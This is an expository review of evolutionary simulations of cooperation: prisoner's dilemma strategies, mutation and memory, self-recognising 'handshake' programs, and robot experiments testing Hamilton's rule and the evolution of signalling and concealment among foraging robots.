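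A mutation that duplicates a program's strategy table need not change its behaviour immediately. For example, duplicating the table CDCD gives CDCDCDCD. The program uses the first half if its opponent cooperated two rounds ago and the second half if the opponent defected, but the halves are identical, so it still plays tit for tat. A later mutation in one half can make it respond differently to an isolated defection and to the second of two in a row. This is useful when players make mistakes, because the program can forgive a single accidental defection and still punish repeated ones.

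Lindgren saw long stable periods end in sudden extinctions, and strategies with longer memories often replaced simpler ones. A follow-up, *Evolutionary dynamics in game-theoretic models* (1997), includes games with a fixed number of rounds, in which game theory predicts that everyone will defect from the start. Universal defection usually did not evolve when the players were spread out in space.

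Seth (1999), in *A Cybernetic Perspective on the Role of Noise*, tested whether memory grows because it is useful, using genomes that could double, split or mutate at a single point. In ten runs of 10,000 generations without mistakes, memory stayed at one move or fell to zero. When each move had a 1% chance of being the opposite of what the genome specified, memory grew in some of the runs. These results are consistent with the idea that longer memory is an adaptation to error, but they do not establish it.

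Seth ran two controls. In the first, he left the moves alone and altered 1% of the payoffs at random. Memory grew just as much, even though no strategy can do anything about a random payoff. In the second, genomes could lengthen as before, but each program could use only the most recent move in its memory. The genomes still grew. Seth concluded that noise had made it easier for the population to drift between genomes of different lengths, whether or not the extra length was useful.

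In another version of the model, programs could refuse partners that had treated them badly, and longer genomes were slightly penalised. Cooperation averaged 86% in this version, compared with 14% when every program had to play every other. Mistakes in the moves, but not random payoffs, now led to longer memory. Longer memory therefore seems to have been an adaptation in the stable, cooperative populations, but largely drift in the unstable ones.

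### How much mutation cooperation can survive

Mutation supplies new strategies but also damages existing ones. In *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) measured the mutation rate at which the damage begins to outweigh the benefit. Each program had five genes, which set its probability of cooperating on the first move and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. All five probabilities started at 0.5, and a mutation replaced one of them with a random number between 0 and 1.

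The programs occupied the 1,024 squares of a 32 × 32 grid and played one round with each of their eight neighbours at every step. The software then removed a random 1% of the programs and filled the gaps with copies of others, chosen in proportion to the points they had accumulated. In structured populations the copies came from neighbouring squares, and in well-mixed ones they could come from anywhere on the grid. The researchers ran each condition 80 times for 500,000 steps and traced the ancestors of a surviving program back to the start.

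When mutation was rare, at 0.5% per gene, structured populations evolved to cooperate. Averaged over the lines of descent, the evolved program cooperated with these probabilities:

| Situation | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| First move | 65% |
| After both cooperated | 99% |
| After cooperating with a defector | 23% |
| After defecting against a cooperator | 32% |
| After both defected | 45% |

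This program retaliates like tit for tat, but it is less likely to stop exploiting a cooperator and more likely to end a run of mutual defection. The averages leave out some variation. In a cooperative population, the reply to mutual defection hardly affects fitness, so the gene for it drifts until defectors invade and selection acts on it again.

The populations switched to defection at higher mutation rates, around 2.5% per gene in structured populations and 1.5% in well-mixed ones. Changing the mutation rate during a run could also move a population back and forth between cooperation and defection.

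Faster turnover, like more mutation, favoured defection. If 1% of the programs are replaced at each step, two neighbours meet about 50 times on average before one of them is replaced, and a higher replacement rate means fewer meetings. Iliopoulos and colleagues explain both effects by how well a program's genes predict its opponent's behaviour. Reciprocity works when neighbours behave like the opponents that the program's ancestors faced. Mutation makes relatives less alike and turnover brings in unfamiliar programs, so both make opponents harder to predict and defection safer.

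On this account, more information should protect cooperation, and it did. Programs that remembered two rounds, which required 21 genes, kept cooperating at higher numbers of mutations per genome than programs that remembered one. Programs that remembered three rounds kept cooperating at still higher numbers. Cooperation also survived higher mutation rates, up to nearly 10% per gene, when each gene was restricted to a definite C or D, perhaps because a mutation then has fewer ways to make a neighbour unpredictable.

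Cardoso, Gracia-Lázaro and Moreno (2020), in *Dynamics of heuristics selection for cooperative behavior*, found much the same pattern using genomes made of weights rather than a table. The weights determined how much an agent's decision depended on whether its neighbour had cooperated with it, how the neighbour had treated others, and how many points the neighbour had earned. A formula combined the weighted information into a probability of cooperating, and the weights stayed fixed for the agent's lifetime of 100 rounds.

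Agents without memory evolved to defect when there was no mutation. Agents with memory mostly cooperated at low mutation rates, and those with longer memories kept cooperating at higher rates. The evolved agents tended to cooperate by default, return cooperation and punish defection strongly. Without mutation, the final level of cooperation ranged from low to full, depending on the initial genomes. Every run reached a high level of cooperation when 5% of newborn agents had one altered bit in their genome, but cooperation almost disappeared when all newborn agents had one.

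Some mutation can therefore be better than none. A 2023 paper by Josef Tkadlec, Christian Hilbe and Nowak found that mutation can increase cooperation, and *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) makes a stronger case for this. Its simulations used populations of up to 100,000 and included games in which the helper gives up almost as much as the recipient gains.

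With 1,000 individuals and strong selection, the population spent nearly all its time cooperating when the mutation rate was between 0.5% and 5%. Below 0.01% it spent more time defecting, and above 5% mutation overwhelmed selection. According to Nowak, mutation has two benefits. When it is frequent, reciprocators appear sooner in a population of defectors. In a large population, it can also maintain a mixture of strategies, which slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation that usually causes cooperative populations to collapse. In a population of only 100, more mutation shortened the periods of cooperation.

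These results seem to contradict those of Iliopoulos and colleagues, but the disagreement is mostly about low mutation rates. Their well-mixed population stopped cooperating at about 1.5% per gene, or about 7.5% per copy across five genes. Nowak's population, which was of similar size, had an upper limit of 5% per individual. The comparison is rough because the games and the methods of mutation differ, but in both models reciprocity breaks down above a certain mutation rate. That rate depends on the length of memory and the structure of the population.

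Memory also affected payoffs in Nowak's simulations. There are 16 deterministic strategies based on the last round and 65,536 based on the last two. With a tiny chance of error added, populations restricted to the 16 never reached the maximum payoff in a prisoner's dilemma, while populations that could use the 65,536 always did. However, one round of memory was enough to reach the maximum in every prisoner's dilemma if strategies could cooperate with probabilities between 0 and 1.

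### Handshakes

In all these experiments, programs gained by cooperating with any program that cooperated in return. In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017), Knight, Harper and colleagues evolved programs that cooperate almost exclusively with their own kind.

Researchers began with 164 strategies from a public software library, including classics, recent designs and programs that had already been evolved to win tournaments. They put every pair of strategies into populations of two to 14 players. At each step, the software copied one player, with probability proportional to its score, and removed another at random. There was no mutation, so one strategy always took over eventually. A strategy is a good invader if it often takes over from a single copy, and a good resister if it usually eliminates a single invader.

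The researchers also evolved three finite automata, the kind of program that García and van Veelen simulated. They call this kind of training "reinforcement" learning, although the automata do not learn while they play. An automaton's fitness was its probability of taking over a population in which it and its opponent each started with half the places, averaged over 150 opponents. The training took fewer than 50 generations.

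Two of the three strategies evolved a handshake, an opening sequence that identifies other copies. The automaton TF1 opens with CCD (cooperate, cooperate, defect) and cooperates if its opponent plays the same three moves. TF2 opens with CD. In populations of 14, TF1 eliminated a single invader 99.7% of the time and TF2 99.5%, compared with 93% for a strategy with no advantage. Only one of the 164 strategies did better, and a person had designed its handshake.

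The following calculation shows how a handshake protects a population. Suppose TF1 plays 100 rounds with tit for tat at the usual payoffs, and defects in every round after the handshake fails. The row player's totals are:

| | Against TF1 | Against tit for tat |
|---|---|---|
| TF1 | 298 | 108 |
| Tit for tat | 103 | 300 |

Two copies of TF1 lose only 2 points each to the handshake, because they both defect in the third round and then cooperate. A lone tit-for-tat player among 13 copies of TF1 earns 103 points in every match. Each TF1 earns 108 in one match and 298 in the other 12. Tit-for-tat scores far below the TF1 players, even though it would have cooperated with them for the whole game if they had done the same.

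TF1's handshake leads to cooperation between copies of TF1, which raises both players' scores, but it discriminates against tit for tat. Compared with full cooperation, it lowers TF1's score in that match by 192 points and tit for tat's by 197. Refusing to cooperate still helps TF1 when it is common, because each TF1 player loses points only in its match with the invader, while the invader loses them in every match. In terms of Hamilton's rule, the handshake directs help towards other carriers of the genes for it, so cooperation can be highly selective even if players meet at random. Knight and colleagues suggest that this may be relevant to the evolution of in-groups and out-groups in human societies.

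TF1 does badly when it is rare. A single copy among 13 tit-for-tat players scores 108 points per match, while the tit-for-tat players score about 285. In a large population, TF1 would need to make up nearly half the players to get ahead. In training it always began as exactly half, so the fitness function started the handshake close to the point where it becomes an advantage. With six copies of each in a population of 12, the size in which TF1 evolved, each TF1 scores 2,138 points in total and each tit-for-tat player 2,118. Knight and colleagues attribute the handshakes to this fitness function, because programs evolved only to maximise their points generally did not defect first. Those programs were the best invaders. One of them took over a population of 14 from a single copy 21% of the time, compared with 7% for a strategy with no advantage.

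The handshake must contain a defection, because a long series of cooperative moves would not distinguish a copy of the strategy from other strategies that cooperate until provoked. Each defection loses points, so selection favours as few as possible. Defecting on the first move is a poor choice because some opponents punish it. However, the researchers also evolved a lookup table that opened with DC (defect, then cooperate) and then played tit for tat with any opponent that did the same, so the defection does not have to come late.

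These programs recognise behaviour and have no access to the other player's genome. TF2 also cooperates with two other strategies in the library that use a similar opening. An impostor could exploit such a system by copying the handshake and then defecting. TF1 limits the damage by retaliating, but "Handshake", a designed strategy in the library, cooperates for the rest of the match once it has seen the right opening. An impostor would earn 5 points a round by defecting against it while "Handshake" earned nothing, which fits the definition of functional deception.

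Mistakes can also disrupt handshakes, because one wrong move at the start can make two copies treat each other as outsiders. The third automaton evolved with a 1% error rate and had no handshake. This is a single case, and the automaton also had fewer states than the other two, but Knight and colleagues expect handshakes to be less successful in noisier games unless they can correct errors.

### Which strategies the modeller includes

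Researchers who evolve tables or automata usually let mutation produce any of a large set of strategies. Many mathematical models contain only a few hand-picked strategies. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, argue that the choice of strategies can determine the result, and that a model should include every strategy of equal complexity.

García and Traulsen's first example uses three familiar strategies: always cooperate, always defect and tit for tat. Two of the three are cooperative, which favours cooperation. All three belong to a set of eight strategies that have an opening move and a fixed reply to each of the opponent's possible last moves. When García and Traulsen included all eight, the population cooperated slightly less, though some of the added strategies had a noticeable effect. One that cooperates once and then always defects, which a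 modeller would normally leave out, could become as common as always defect.

A restricted set of strategies can also make cooperation look harder than it is. Song and colleagues studied a one-off signalling game on a grid with eight strategies, one of which always signals an intention to cooperate and then defects. When the temptation to defect was fairly strong and using a more complicated strategy moderately reduced a player's payoff, these false signallers spread by exploiting players that trusted the signal. Silent defectors, which avoided that reduction, then displaced the false signallers. Players that cooperated only with signallers displaced the silent defectors, and the cycle began again. False signalling reduced cooperation but never took over permanently.

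Including every possible strategy in a model becomes impractical as memory grows. García and Traulsen recommend that modellers then specify only how genomes encode strategies and let evolution produce the strategies, as Lindgren did. This removes the bias that comes from choosing which strategies to include but makes the results depend on the encoding.

### The coding and the reach of mutation

An evolved table is easy to examine. Researchers can repeat a run from the same starting conditions, read the winning genome, and calculate its score against any opponent. So they can establish quite reliably which strategies win under a given coding, set of payoffs and mutation rule, though a different mutation rule can produce a different winner.

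In Nowak's simulations, a mutant draws a completely new strategy instead of inheriting a slightly altered version of its parent's. In most of the simulations, each gene had a one-in-three chance of almost certain cooperation and the same chance of almost certain defection. Most of the successful strategies lie near those extremes. When Nowak instead drew every probability of cooperating evenly between them, evolution reached the maximum payoff in only a few games. Part of the success therefore comes from a mutation rule that often produces the right kind of strategy.

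More realistic mutation rules tend to make cooperation harder to evolve. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* drops the assumption that every strategy is equally likely to mutate into any other. Reasonable alternatives led to less cooperation in both games it examines, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a group game with punishment.

Even under the stricter rules, strategies are coded so that each mutation changes a complete reply to a recognisable situation. A robot's neural network has no such coding, so a strategy's success in a game table is little evidence of whether evolution could build it in a robot. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, reciprocity persisted once the researchers introduced it into the population, but it never arose by itself.

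## Robot experiments on cooperation and altruism

A robot can help another robot push a heavy object, or give away food it has collected, without recognising the other robot or remembering who helped it before. Markus Waibel and Dario Floreano, roboticists in Lausanne, Switzerland, and the biologist Laurent Keller evolved small neural networks for such tasks to find out when helping spreads.

### Pushing tokens

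Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, simulated teams of ten robots that collected tokens in an arena 50 cm square. The robots had two wheels, and they could sense nearby objects and the colour of the walls. They earned points by pushing tokens to a white wall:

- A small token needed one robot and gave that robot 1 point.
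- A large token needed at least two robots and gave every member of the team 1 point, including members that had not helped.

Each genome specified the 32 connection strengths of a robot's network. Populations of 100 teams evolved for 300 generations, and the researchers ran each version of the experiment 20 times.

Floreano and Keller report that when the arena contained only large tokens, robots in all 20 populations evolved to push them together. This was cooperation rather than altruism, because the robots that pushed also benefited.

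When the arena contained six small tokens and four large ones, unrelated robots, whose genomes were no more alike within teams than between them, concentrated on small tokens, while clones, which all had the same genome, concentrated on large ones. A robot earned 1 point for either kind, but large tokens were harder to deliver, and a robot that stuck to small tokens still received a point for every large one its team-mates brought in. Clones therefore lowered their own scores by pushing large tokens.

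Relatedness matters because it determines how many points each genome earns. If all ten robots carry the same genome, a large token earns that genome 10 points and a small token earns it 1. In a team of unrelated robots, either token earns the pusher's genome 1 point, and the other 9 points from a large token go to genomes that compete with it for places in the next generation. Relatedness had a similar effect on robots that used light to signal where food was.

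Waibel and Floreano's team confirmed the role of the scoring rule by changing it partway through a run. For the first 300 generations, a large token gave 5 points to each of the two robots that pushed it, and unrelated robots evolved to favour large tokens. The researchers then split the 10 points equally among the whole team. By generation 500, the robots favoured small tokens and the teams scored less than before. The robots still delivered some large tokens, probably because their simple networks could not reliably tell the two sizes apart.

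Selection produced this decline even though the average robot ended up worse off. A robot that switched to small tokens lowered its team's total but raised its own score relative to its team-mates, and only relative score affected how many copies it left.

### Individual scores and team scores

In the experiments described so far, the software copied unrelated robots according to their own scores. The researchers also tried copying them according to the team's total, which changes the level of selection. With both kinds of token in the arena, the four combinations gave these results:

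| Team members | Score that determined copying | Favoured tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Clones | Individual | Large |
| Clones | Team | Large |
| Unrelated | Individual | Small |
| Unrelated | Team | Large |

The level of selection made no difference to clones, because a genome's chance of being copied depended on the same total either way, but it reversed the result for unrelated robots. When the software copies teams, every member has the same expected number of offspring, so a robot gains nothing by outscoring its team-mates. A large token adds 10 points to the team's total and a small one adds 1. Under this rule, pushing large tokens counts as cooperation rather than altruism, because it is also better for the pusher's own fitness.

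When team members have different genomes, team scoring makes it hard for selection to pick out the good ones, because a poor forager in a good team leaves as many copies as the team's best forager. Unrelated robots that evolved under team scoring performed worst of the four groups when the arena contained only small tokens.

When there were only small tokens, unrelated robots selected on individual scores collected the most, because a team of ten different robots tests ten genomes at once, while a team of clones tests only one. This advantage disappeared when the researchers equalised the number of genomes and trials.

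Clones may also find it easier to coordinate. In the arena with only large tokens, clones outperformed unrelated robots even when a large token earned points only for the two robots that pushed it. Waibel and colleagues suggest this is because an unrelated robot has to work with nine different partners, which change every generation, while a clone works only with copies of itself. Part of the difference between clones and unrelated robots may therefore not be due to altruism.

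### Setting relatedness, cost and benefit

The token experiments show that relatedness matters, but they cannot test Hamilton's rule (rb > c) precisely, because the cost of pushing a large token depended on the time and effort it took.

This problem is harder for biologists who study wild animals. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, a field study of birds that help to raise others' young, combines separate estimates of a helper's effect on the brood, the breeding male's survival and its own survival. It estimates the average relatedness of helper to brood at 0.16. Each estimate adds uncertainty to the comparison of rb with c.

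In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) avoided these estimates by building all three quantities into the experiment. Groups of eight simulated robots pushed eight food items to a white wall, and each item could be pushed by one robot. The network had two outputs for the wheels and a third that determined whether the robot kept or shared each item it delivered. If the robot kept the item, it received c points. If it shared the item, it received nothing and the other seven robots divided b points equally.

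The genome had 33 genes, one for each connection in the network. Each population contained 200 groups, or 1,600 robots, and evolved for 500 generations. The software selected parents from the whole population, and a robot's chance of selection was proportional to its individual score.

The researchers controlled relatedness by copying genomes before each generation began its trials. They drew the founders of each group at random from the new genomes, so different founders were unrelated on average, and then cloned them in fixed proportions:

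| Genomes in a group of eight | Relatedness (r) |
|---|---|
| Eight robots assigned at random | 0 |
| Three copies, three copies and two copies | 0.25 |
| Six copies and two single robots | 0.54 |
| Seven copies and one single robot | 0.75 |
| Eight copies | 1 |

Waibel (2007), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Artificial Ants*, calculates relatedness in these groups as the average probability that a randomly chosen group-mate is a clone. In a group of seven clones and one robot that is not a clone of them, each of the seven has six clones among its seven group-mates, and the eighth has none. The average is 7/8 × 6/7, or 0.75. Because group-mates also compete with one another for places in the next generation, exact values require a small correction, which Waibel put at about 0.3% or less.

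### Altruism without recognition

Suppose keeping an item is worth 1 point and sharing it is worth 2 points to the rest of the group. In a group of seven clones and one robot with a different genome, a robot that shares gives up 1 point, and each of the others gains 2/7 of a point. If the sharer is one of the seven clones, the other six clones gain about 1.7 points in total. If it is the eighth robot, it has no clones in the group to benefit. Averaged over all eight robots, sharing brings 1.5 points to copies of the sharer's genome, which is r × b, or 0.75 × 2. This is more than the 1 point the sharer gives up, so genomes that share leave more copies.

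The robots could not distinguish clones from other robots, because they all looked alike, started in random positions, and had networks that could not store information about past encounters. When a robot shared food, the software divided it equally among the other seven robots in the group, whatever their genomes. In some groups, all of the shared food went to competitors. Altruism could still spread because, on average, enough of the benefit reached other robots with the same genome for sharing.

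The handshake programs in the prisoner's dilemma also directed help towards copies of themselves, but they identified them by testing their opponents. In the robot experiment, the researchers sorted the robots when they formed the groups. Waibel and colleagues compare their groups to insect colonies, in which sterile workers help their mother, the queen, to reproduce.

### When sharing spread

The researchers tested five values of relatedness (r) with five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b), and evolved 20 independent populations for each of the 25 combinations. The lowest ratio was 0.01, and the other four matched the four positive values of r. At first the robots behaved at random and shared about half of the few food items they delivered. The proportion they shared, which was the measure of altruism, then rose to a high level wherever r was greater than c/b and fell to a low level wherever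 r was smaller.

Waibel's thesis contains an earlier version of the experiment that looks more closely at the threshold. It used cost-to-benefit ratios just below r, equal to r and just above it. After 500 generations, the robots shared these proportions of their food:

| Relatedness | c/b = r − 0.1 | c/b = r | c/b = r + 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 48% | 11% |
| 0.75 | 89% | 53% | 13% |
| 0.54 | 88% | 46% | 10% |
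| 0.25 | 90% | 47% | 6% |

A small change in the ratio turned populations that shared most of their food into populations that kept nearly all of it. Waibel fitted a line to each row and estimated that the switch occurred at ratios of 0.99, 0.75, 0.53 and 0.24, each close to the corresponding value of r.

When r equals c/b, keeping and sharing are equally good for the genome, so the rule predicts that altruism will drift. In the 2011 experiment, average altruism in these treatments stayed near its starting value of 0.5, but the standardised variance between populations was more than ten times as high as in treatments on either side of the threshold. This variance shows that selection was no longer holding the populations to a particular level of altruism, which the average alone could not show.

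Even far from the threshold, altruism never quite reached 0 or 100%, because mutation kept producing a few robots that shared food in selfish populations and a few that didn't in altruistic ones. The populations came closer to these extremes as the difference between r and c/b grew, which the theory of mutation–selection balance predicts.

The thesis also reports a treatment in which neither keeping nor sharing food could benefit a robot's genome, because the robots were unrelated and the reward for keeping food was zero. Six of the 20 populations went extinct because every robot in them scored zero. Nothing in this treatment selected for the ability to find food. The 2011 experiment used a minimum ratio of 0.01 to avoid this problem.

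### Large mutations and interacting genes

Derivations of Hamilton's rule often assume that mutations have small effects on fitness and that genes do not interact. To test these assumptions in the robots, the researchers took 4,000 evolved robots from a treatment that favoured selfishness and 4,000 from one that favoured altruism. They changed one random gene in each robot by 32 on a scale from 0 to 255, a typical size for a mutation in the experiment, and compared its behaviour before and after. They also tested whether a mutation had a different effect when another gene had already mutated.

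| Result of the mutation | Selfish treatment | Altruistic treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the amount of food collected by more than 25% | 40% | 44% |
| Changed the proportion shared by more than 25% | 14% | 45% |
| Had an effect that depended on another gene | 59% | 58% |

Many mutations therefore had large effects, and most interacted with other genes (epistasis). A single mutation could also affect both foraging and sharing (pleiotropy). In the altruistic treatment, 432 mutations had a statistically significant effect on sharing, and 189 of them also affected foraging, compared with about 63 expected if the two effects were independent. The evidence from the selfish treatment is much weaker, because only 140 mutations there had a significant effect on sharing, fewer than chance alone could produce at the 5% significance level.

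According to the Los Angeles Times' *Simulation upholds a theory of natural selection* (2011), Waibel was surprised that the robots followed the rule so closely, since one gene could affect many traits. Troy Day, a mathematical biologist who did not take part in the study, found the data convincing.

### Did the payoffs guarantee the result?

MIT Technology Review quotes Nowak, a longtime critic of the rule, as saying that the study "tells us nothing about whether Hamilton's rule makes a correct prediction" for real biological systems.

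A more technical objection is that the scoring system made Hamilton's rule hold. A robot's score was c for each item it kept plus b/7 for each item that a group-mate shared. Leaving aside differences in foraging skill, this has the same form as the fitness equation from which the rule follows by algebra. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (2018) explains that whether the rule holds with costs and benefits of this kind depends on the fitness function and the population structure, and the researchers chose both for their robots.

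In particular, they chose payoffs that add together, as the derivation assumes. Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013) argue that in most evolutionary processes the effects of individual actions do not add up this way.

Waibel and colleagues acknowledge that their payoffs were additive, but they justify the experiment by the complicated way genes determined behaviour. No single gene specified altruism, and a mutation that made a robot share more could also make it steer badly. They also argue that interactions between genes are similar to non-additive payoffs, because in both cases the effect of one gene on fitness depends on another.

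The objection is largely right about the direction of selection. Once the researchers had fixed the scores and groups, anyone could calculate that, if rb exceeded c, a robot that shared more and foraged equally well would leave more copies of its genome. But the calculation does not show that random changes to 33 connection strengths would produce such robots, or that side effects on steering would not interfere. The experiment showed that sharing could evolve in the predicted direction in a network where most mutations interacted with other genes.

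The argument about interacting genes is a less persuasive defence of the rule itself, because interactions within a robot's genome do not change how much a shared item is worth to the robot's group-mates. A harder test would use payoffs that do not simply add together, such as those of tit for tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The advantage of setting costs and benefits in advance was that the researchers knew the threshold before the populations evolved, so the robot experiment tested a prediction that could have failed. No experiment could contradict the most general version of the rule, which takes its costs and benefits from the fitnesses in the population, because that version covers every case of natural selection, as *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes.

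### From simulation to real robots

All of these populations evolved in simulation because evolving them on real robots would have taken far too long. Waibel calculated that evolution required 781 days of robot time for the experiments in which he later transferred evolved networks to real robots. Twenty computers simulated this in less than a day.

Waibel tested the best team from each of 40 evolutionary runs on real robots. Each team had six clones, and the arena contained eight small tokens and two large ones. The real robots scored 35% lower on average than the same teams in simulation. They collected 73% fewer small tokens but more than four times as many large ones.

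Collisions were the main cause of the discrepancy. The real robots had protruding sensors and connectors, so the outcome of a collision could depend on tiny differences in movement. The simulator approximated this by giving a robot some chance of stopping when it hit something. Robots that push a large token together almost always touch, so errors in the collision model affected the behaviour under study.

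Evolution in simulation was still useful, since the evolved teams scored about five times as high on real robots as teams with random networks. But the measurements are hard to reconcile with Floreano and Keller's statement that real robots behaved the same way as simulated ones in the experiments they reviewed. The 2011 paper, which did not include its own transfer to real robots, makes the weaker claim that the behaviour was similar in earlier work.

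The discrepancy matters more for the token experiments than for the test of Hamilton's rule. The simulator may have misrepresented how hard large tokens are to push, and therefore how much a robot gives up by pushing one. If the teams had evolved on real robots, the balance between large and small tokens might have been different. In the 2011 experiment, the software awarded c or b after each delivery. Inaccurate collisions could change how many items the robots delivered, but not the ratio of cost to benefit for each item, so the threshold would probably stay the same.

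Testing evolved networks on real robots shows whether a behaviour persists outside the simulator, but not which behaviour would have evolved there. Winfield describes the token experiments as using physical robots, and counts the small differences between real motors, wheels and sensors as a strength of such models. Those differences could affect the teams transferred to robots, but they did not affect selection during the simulated generations.

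Winfield also points out that evolutionary robotics models artificial selection, like animal breeding, and usually evolves robots only a short way from a starting design. The robots in the 2011 experiment began with a neuron for sharing food and a rule that divided it equally. The experiment can therefore explain when sharing becomes common, but not how animals first acquired the ability to share.

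## Robot experiments on signalling, concealment and deception

Sharing food changed other robots' scores but gave them nothing to respond to. A signal works only if other robots respond to it, so signalling and responding have to evolve together. Floreano, Keller and their colleagues studied how this happens in robots that could switch on a blue light.

### Lights, food and poison

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues simulated colonies of ten robots in a square arena three metres wide. A food source and a poison source stood near opposite corners. Both emitted red light that robots could detect from anywhere, but a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper underneath, which was grey for food and black for poison. Every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained a point if it was on food and lost one if it was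 on poison. Each colony had ten one-minute trials.

Producing blue light did not in itself lower a robot's score. However, only eight robots could feed at once, and robots at the food sometimes pushed each other away, so a robot that attracted others could lose points.

Each robot's neural network had ten inputs. Eight gave the amounts of red and blue light in each quarter of the robot's field of view, and the other two registered food and poison. The three outputs controlled the robot's two tracks and its light, which was on whenever the third output was above zero. The network had 30 connections, each encoded in eight bits, so a genome had 240 bits. The network's only memory was in the food and poison inputs, which faded to about a third of their initial value within a second of the robot leaving the paper.

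In this network, one connection runs from the food input to the light. A strongly negative value tends to switch the light off at food, and a strongly positive value tends to switch it on. Mutation, which changed an average of 2.4 bits per genome, could therefore easily produce either signalling or concealment.

Populations of 100 colonies evolved for 500 generations. Each colony consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots, and the software copied either the best 20% of individuals or all members of the best 20% of colonies. The researchers ran each of the four combinations 20 times and also ran control populations with the lights disabled.

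| Colony members | Selection | Effect of working lights on colony score | Where robots tended to signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colony | Higher | Near food or near poison |
| Clones | Individual | Higher | Near food or near poison |
| Unrelated | Colony | Higher | Near food or near poison |
| Unrelated | Individual | Lower | Away from food |

### Two conventions among clones

In 20 populations, each colony was made up of clones and selection acted on whole colonies. Robots in 12 of these populations signalled mostly near food, and those in the other eight signalled mostly near poison. The signal, a blue light, attracted robots in all 12 food-signalling populations and repelled them in seven of the eight poison-signalling ones.

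Signalling food worked better than signalling poison, with average scores of 260 and 197 respectively. Floreano and colleagues suggest this is because a robot can keep signalling food for as long as it feeds, and its blue light remains visible when the crowd blocks the food's red light.

Even so, no population switched conventions in the last 200 generations. A mutation in a clone colony affects all ten robots, but it may change only the signal or only the response. If robots that approach blue light start to shine at the poison, they gather there. A population would have to pass through this worse stage to reach the better convention.

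A signalling convention is easier to abandon when robots follow it less consistently. Among robots that used the poison signal, clones under colony selection gave it 82% of the time when they detected poison, compared with 18% for clones under individual selection and 24% for unrelated robots under colony selection. In the last 200 generations, three populations of clones under individual selection and one of unrelated robots under colony selection switched from signalling poison to signalling food.

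### How the light became misleading

When unrelated robots competed as individuals, however, robots in all 20 populations tended to light up when they were far from food. Blue light still attracted robots in 17 of the populations. The colonies scored lower than colonies without working lights.

This is puzzling at first, because robots that ignored a misleading light should have done better and spread. Floreano and colleagues propose that the attraction evolved earlier, when following the light was still useful:

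1. Random light. The first robots switched their lights on and off regardless of where they were.
2. Crowding. Selection favoured robots that found food and stayed there. Since most robots were then near the food, so was most of the blue light.
3. Attraction. Robots that drove towards blue light found food sooner and left more copies.
4. Exploitation. Once robots followed blue light, shining at food attracted competitors, while shining elsewhere could keep them away from it.

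The evidence is stronger for the first three steps than for the last. In a separate experiment, the researchers forced robots to shine at random, and attraction to blue light evolved as expected. In the original populations, attraction weakened during the last 200 generations, which is consistent with receivers slowly adapting to a misleading signal.

The first three steps also explain how signalling can begin. In theory, neither signalling nor responding is useful without the other, so a population without communication tends to stay that way (Montes-Gonzalez, 2026, *The value of information and the emergence of communication*). Here the crowd at the food provided information before any robot had evolved to send it, so a response could evolve first.

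The fourth step depends on a benefit to the sender, which is harder to establish. The lower colony scores show that working lights harmed the robots on average, but not how much an individual gained by shining away from food. Floreano and colleagues interpret the light as a strategy for reducing competition, which is plausible. However, selection might mainly have favoured robots that stayed dark at food, while light elsewhere persisted because it did little harm to the robots that produced it. Average colony scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

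### Silence at the food

In a second study, *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) tracked the treatment with unrelated, competing robots generation by generation. They used the same type of arena and a slightly larger network, with 11 inputs and 264 bits per genome, and again evolved 20 populations for 500 generations.

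They measured how much the blue light revealed about the direction of the food. At each moment before a robot reached the food, they ranked the four quarters of its field of view from brightest to darkest in blue and noted which one contained the food. If p₁ to p₄ are the proportions of the time that the food was in each of the ranked quarters, then

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ and I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4

H is the uncertainty about where the food is. The information index I is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any of the four quarters, and 1 if it is always in the quarter with the same rank.

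The researchers first made every robot shine at random half the time. From generation 3 onwards, blue light was significantly brighter near food than elsewhere, and after generation 9 the light attracted robots. These results confirmed the first three steps of the earlier explanation.

They then let light production evolve. At first the robots still shone about half the time wherever they were, and the light provided more information about the food's location as they became better at finding food. This information peaked in generation 16 at I = 0.12. That would mean the food was in the brightest quarter about 52% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, if it was equally likely to be in any of the other three quarters.

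Shining near food now attracted competitors, and selection reduced it. The information the robots' light provided fell steeply until generation 46. After generation 52, robots were much less likely to shine near food than near poison, and in almost every generation they were also less likely to shine near food than in the rest of the arena.

Receivers changed later than senders. Attraction to blue light kept rising for 20 generations after information had peaked, until generation 36, and then declined until about generation 200. It never declined in this way in the populations with random light.

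Press coverage made the two studies easy to confuse. Yong (2009), in *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, reported the second study accurately in most respects, but said its robots evolved both to conceal information and to deceive. Mitri and colleagues' title for that study refers to "information suppression". The main finding of the 2007 study was that robots lit up in misleading places, while that of the 2009 study was that they stayed dark at the food.

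Robots in both studies shone less at food than elsewhere, so the underlying behaviour may have been much the same, but the two descriptions of it are not equivalent. A robot that stays dark at food withholds useful information from others. It misleads them only if its signal also makes them do worse than they would have done without it. The 2007 comparison with disabled lights provides some evidence that this happened, whereas the 2009 study compared evolved light with random light to show that information had declined.

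### Why some robots kept signalling

Selection never completely removed the information that the robots' light gave about food. Over the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near food, but 11.2% did so for more than half the time they were there. Robots also varied in their response to blue light, which repelled about a third of them and attracted a similar share more than twice as strongly as average.

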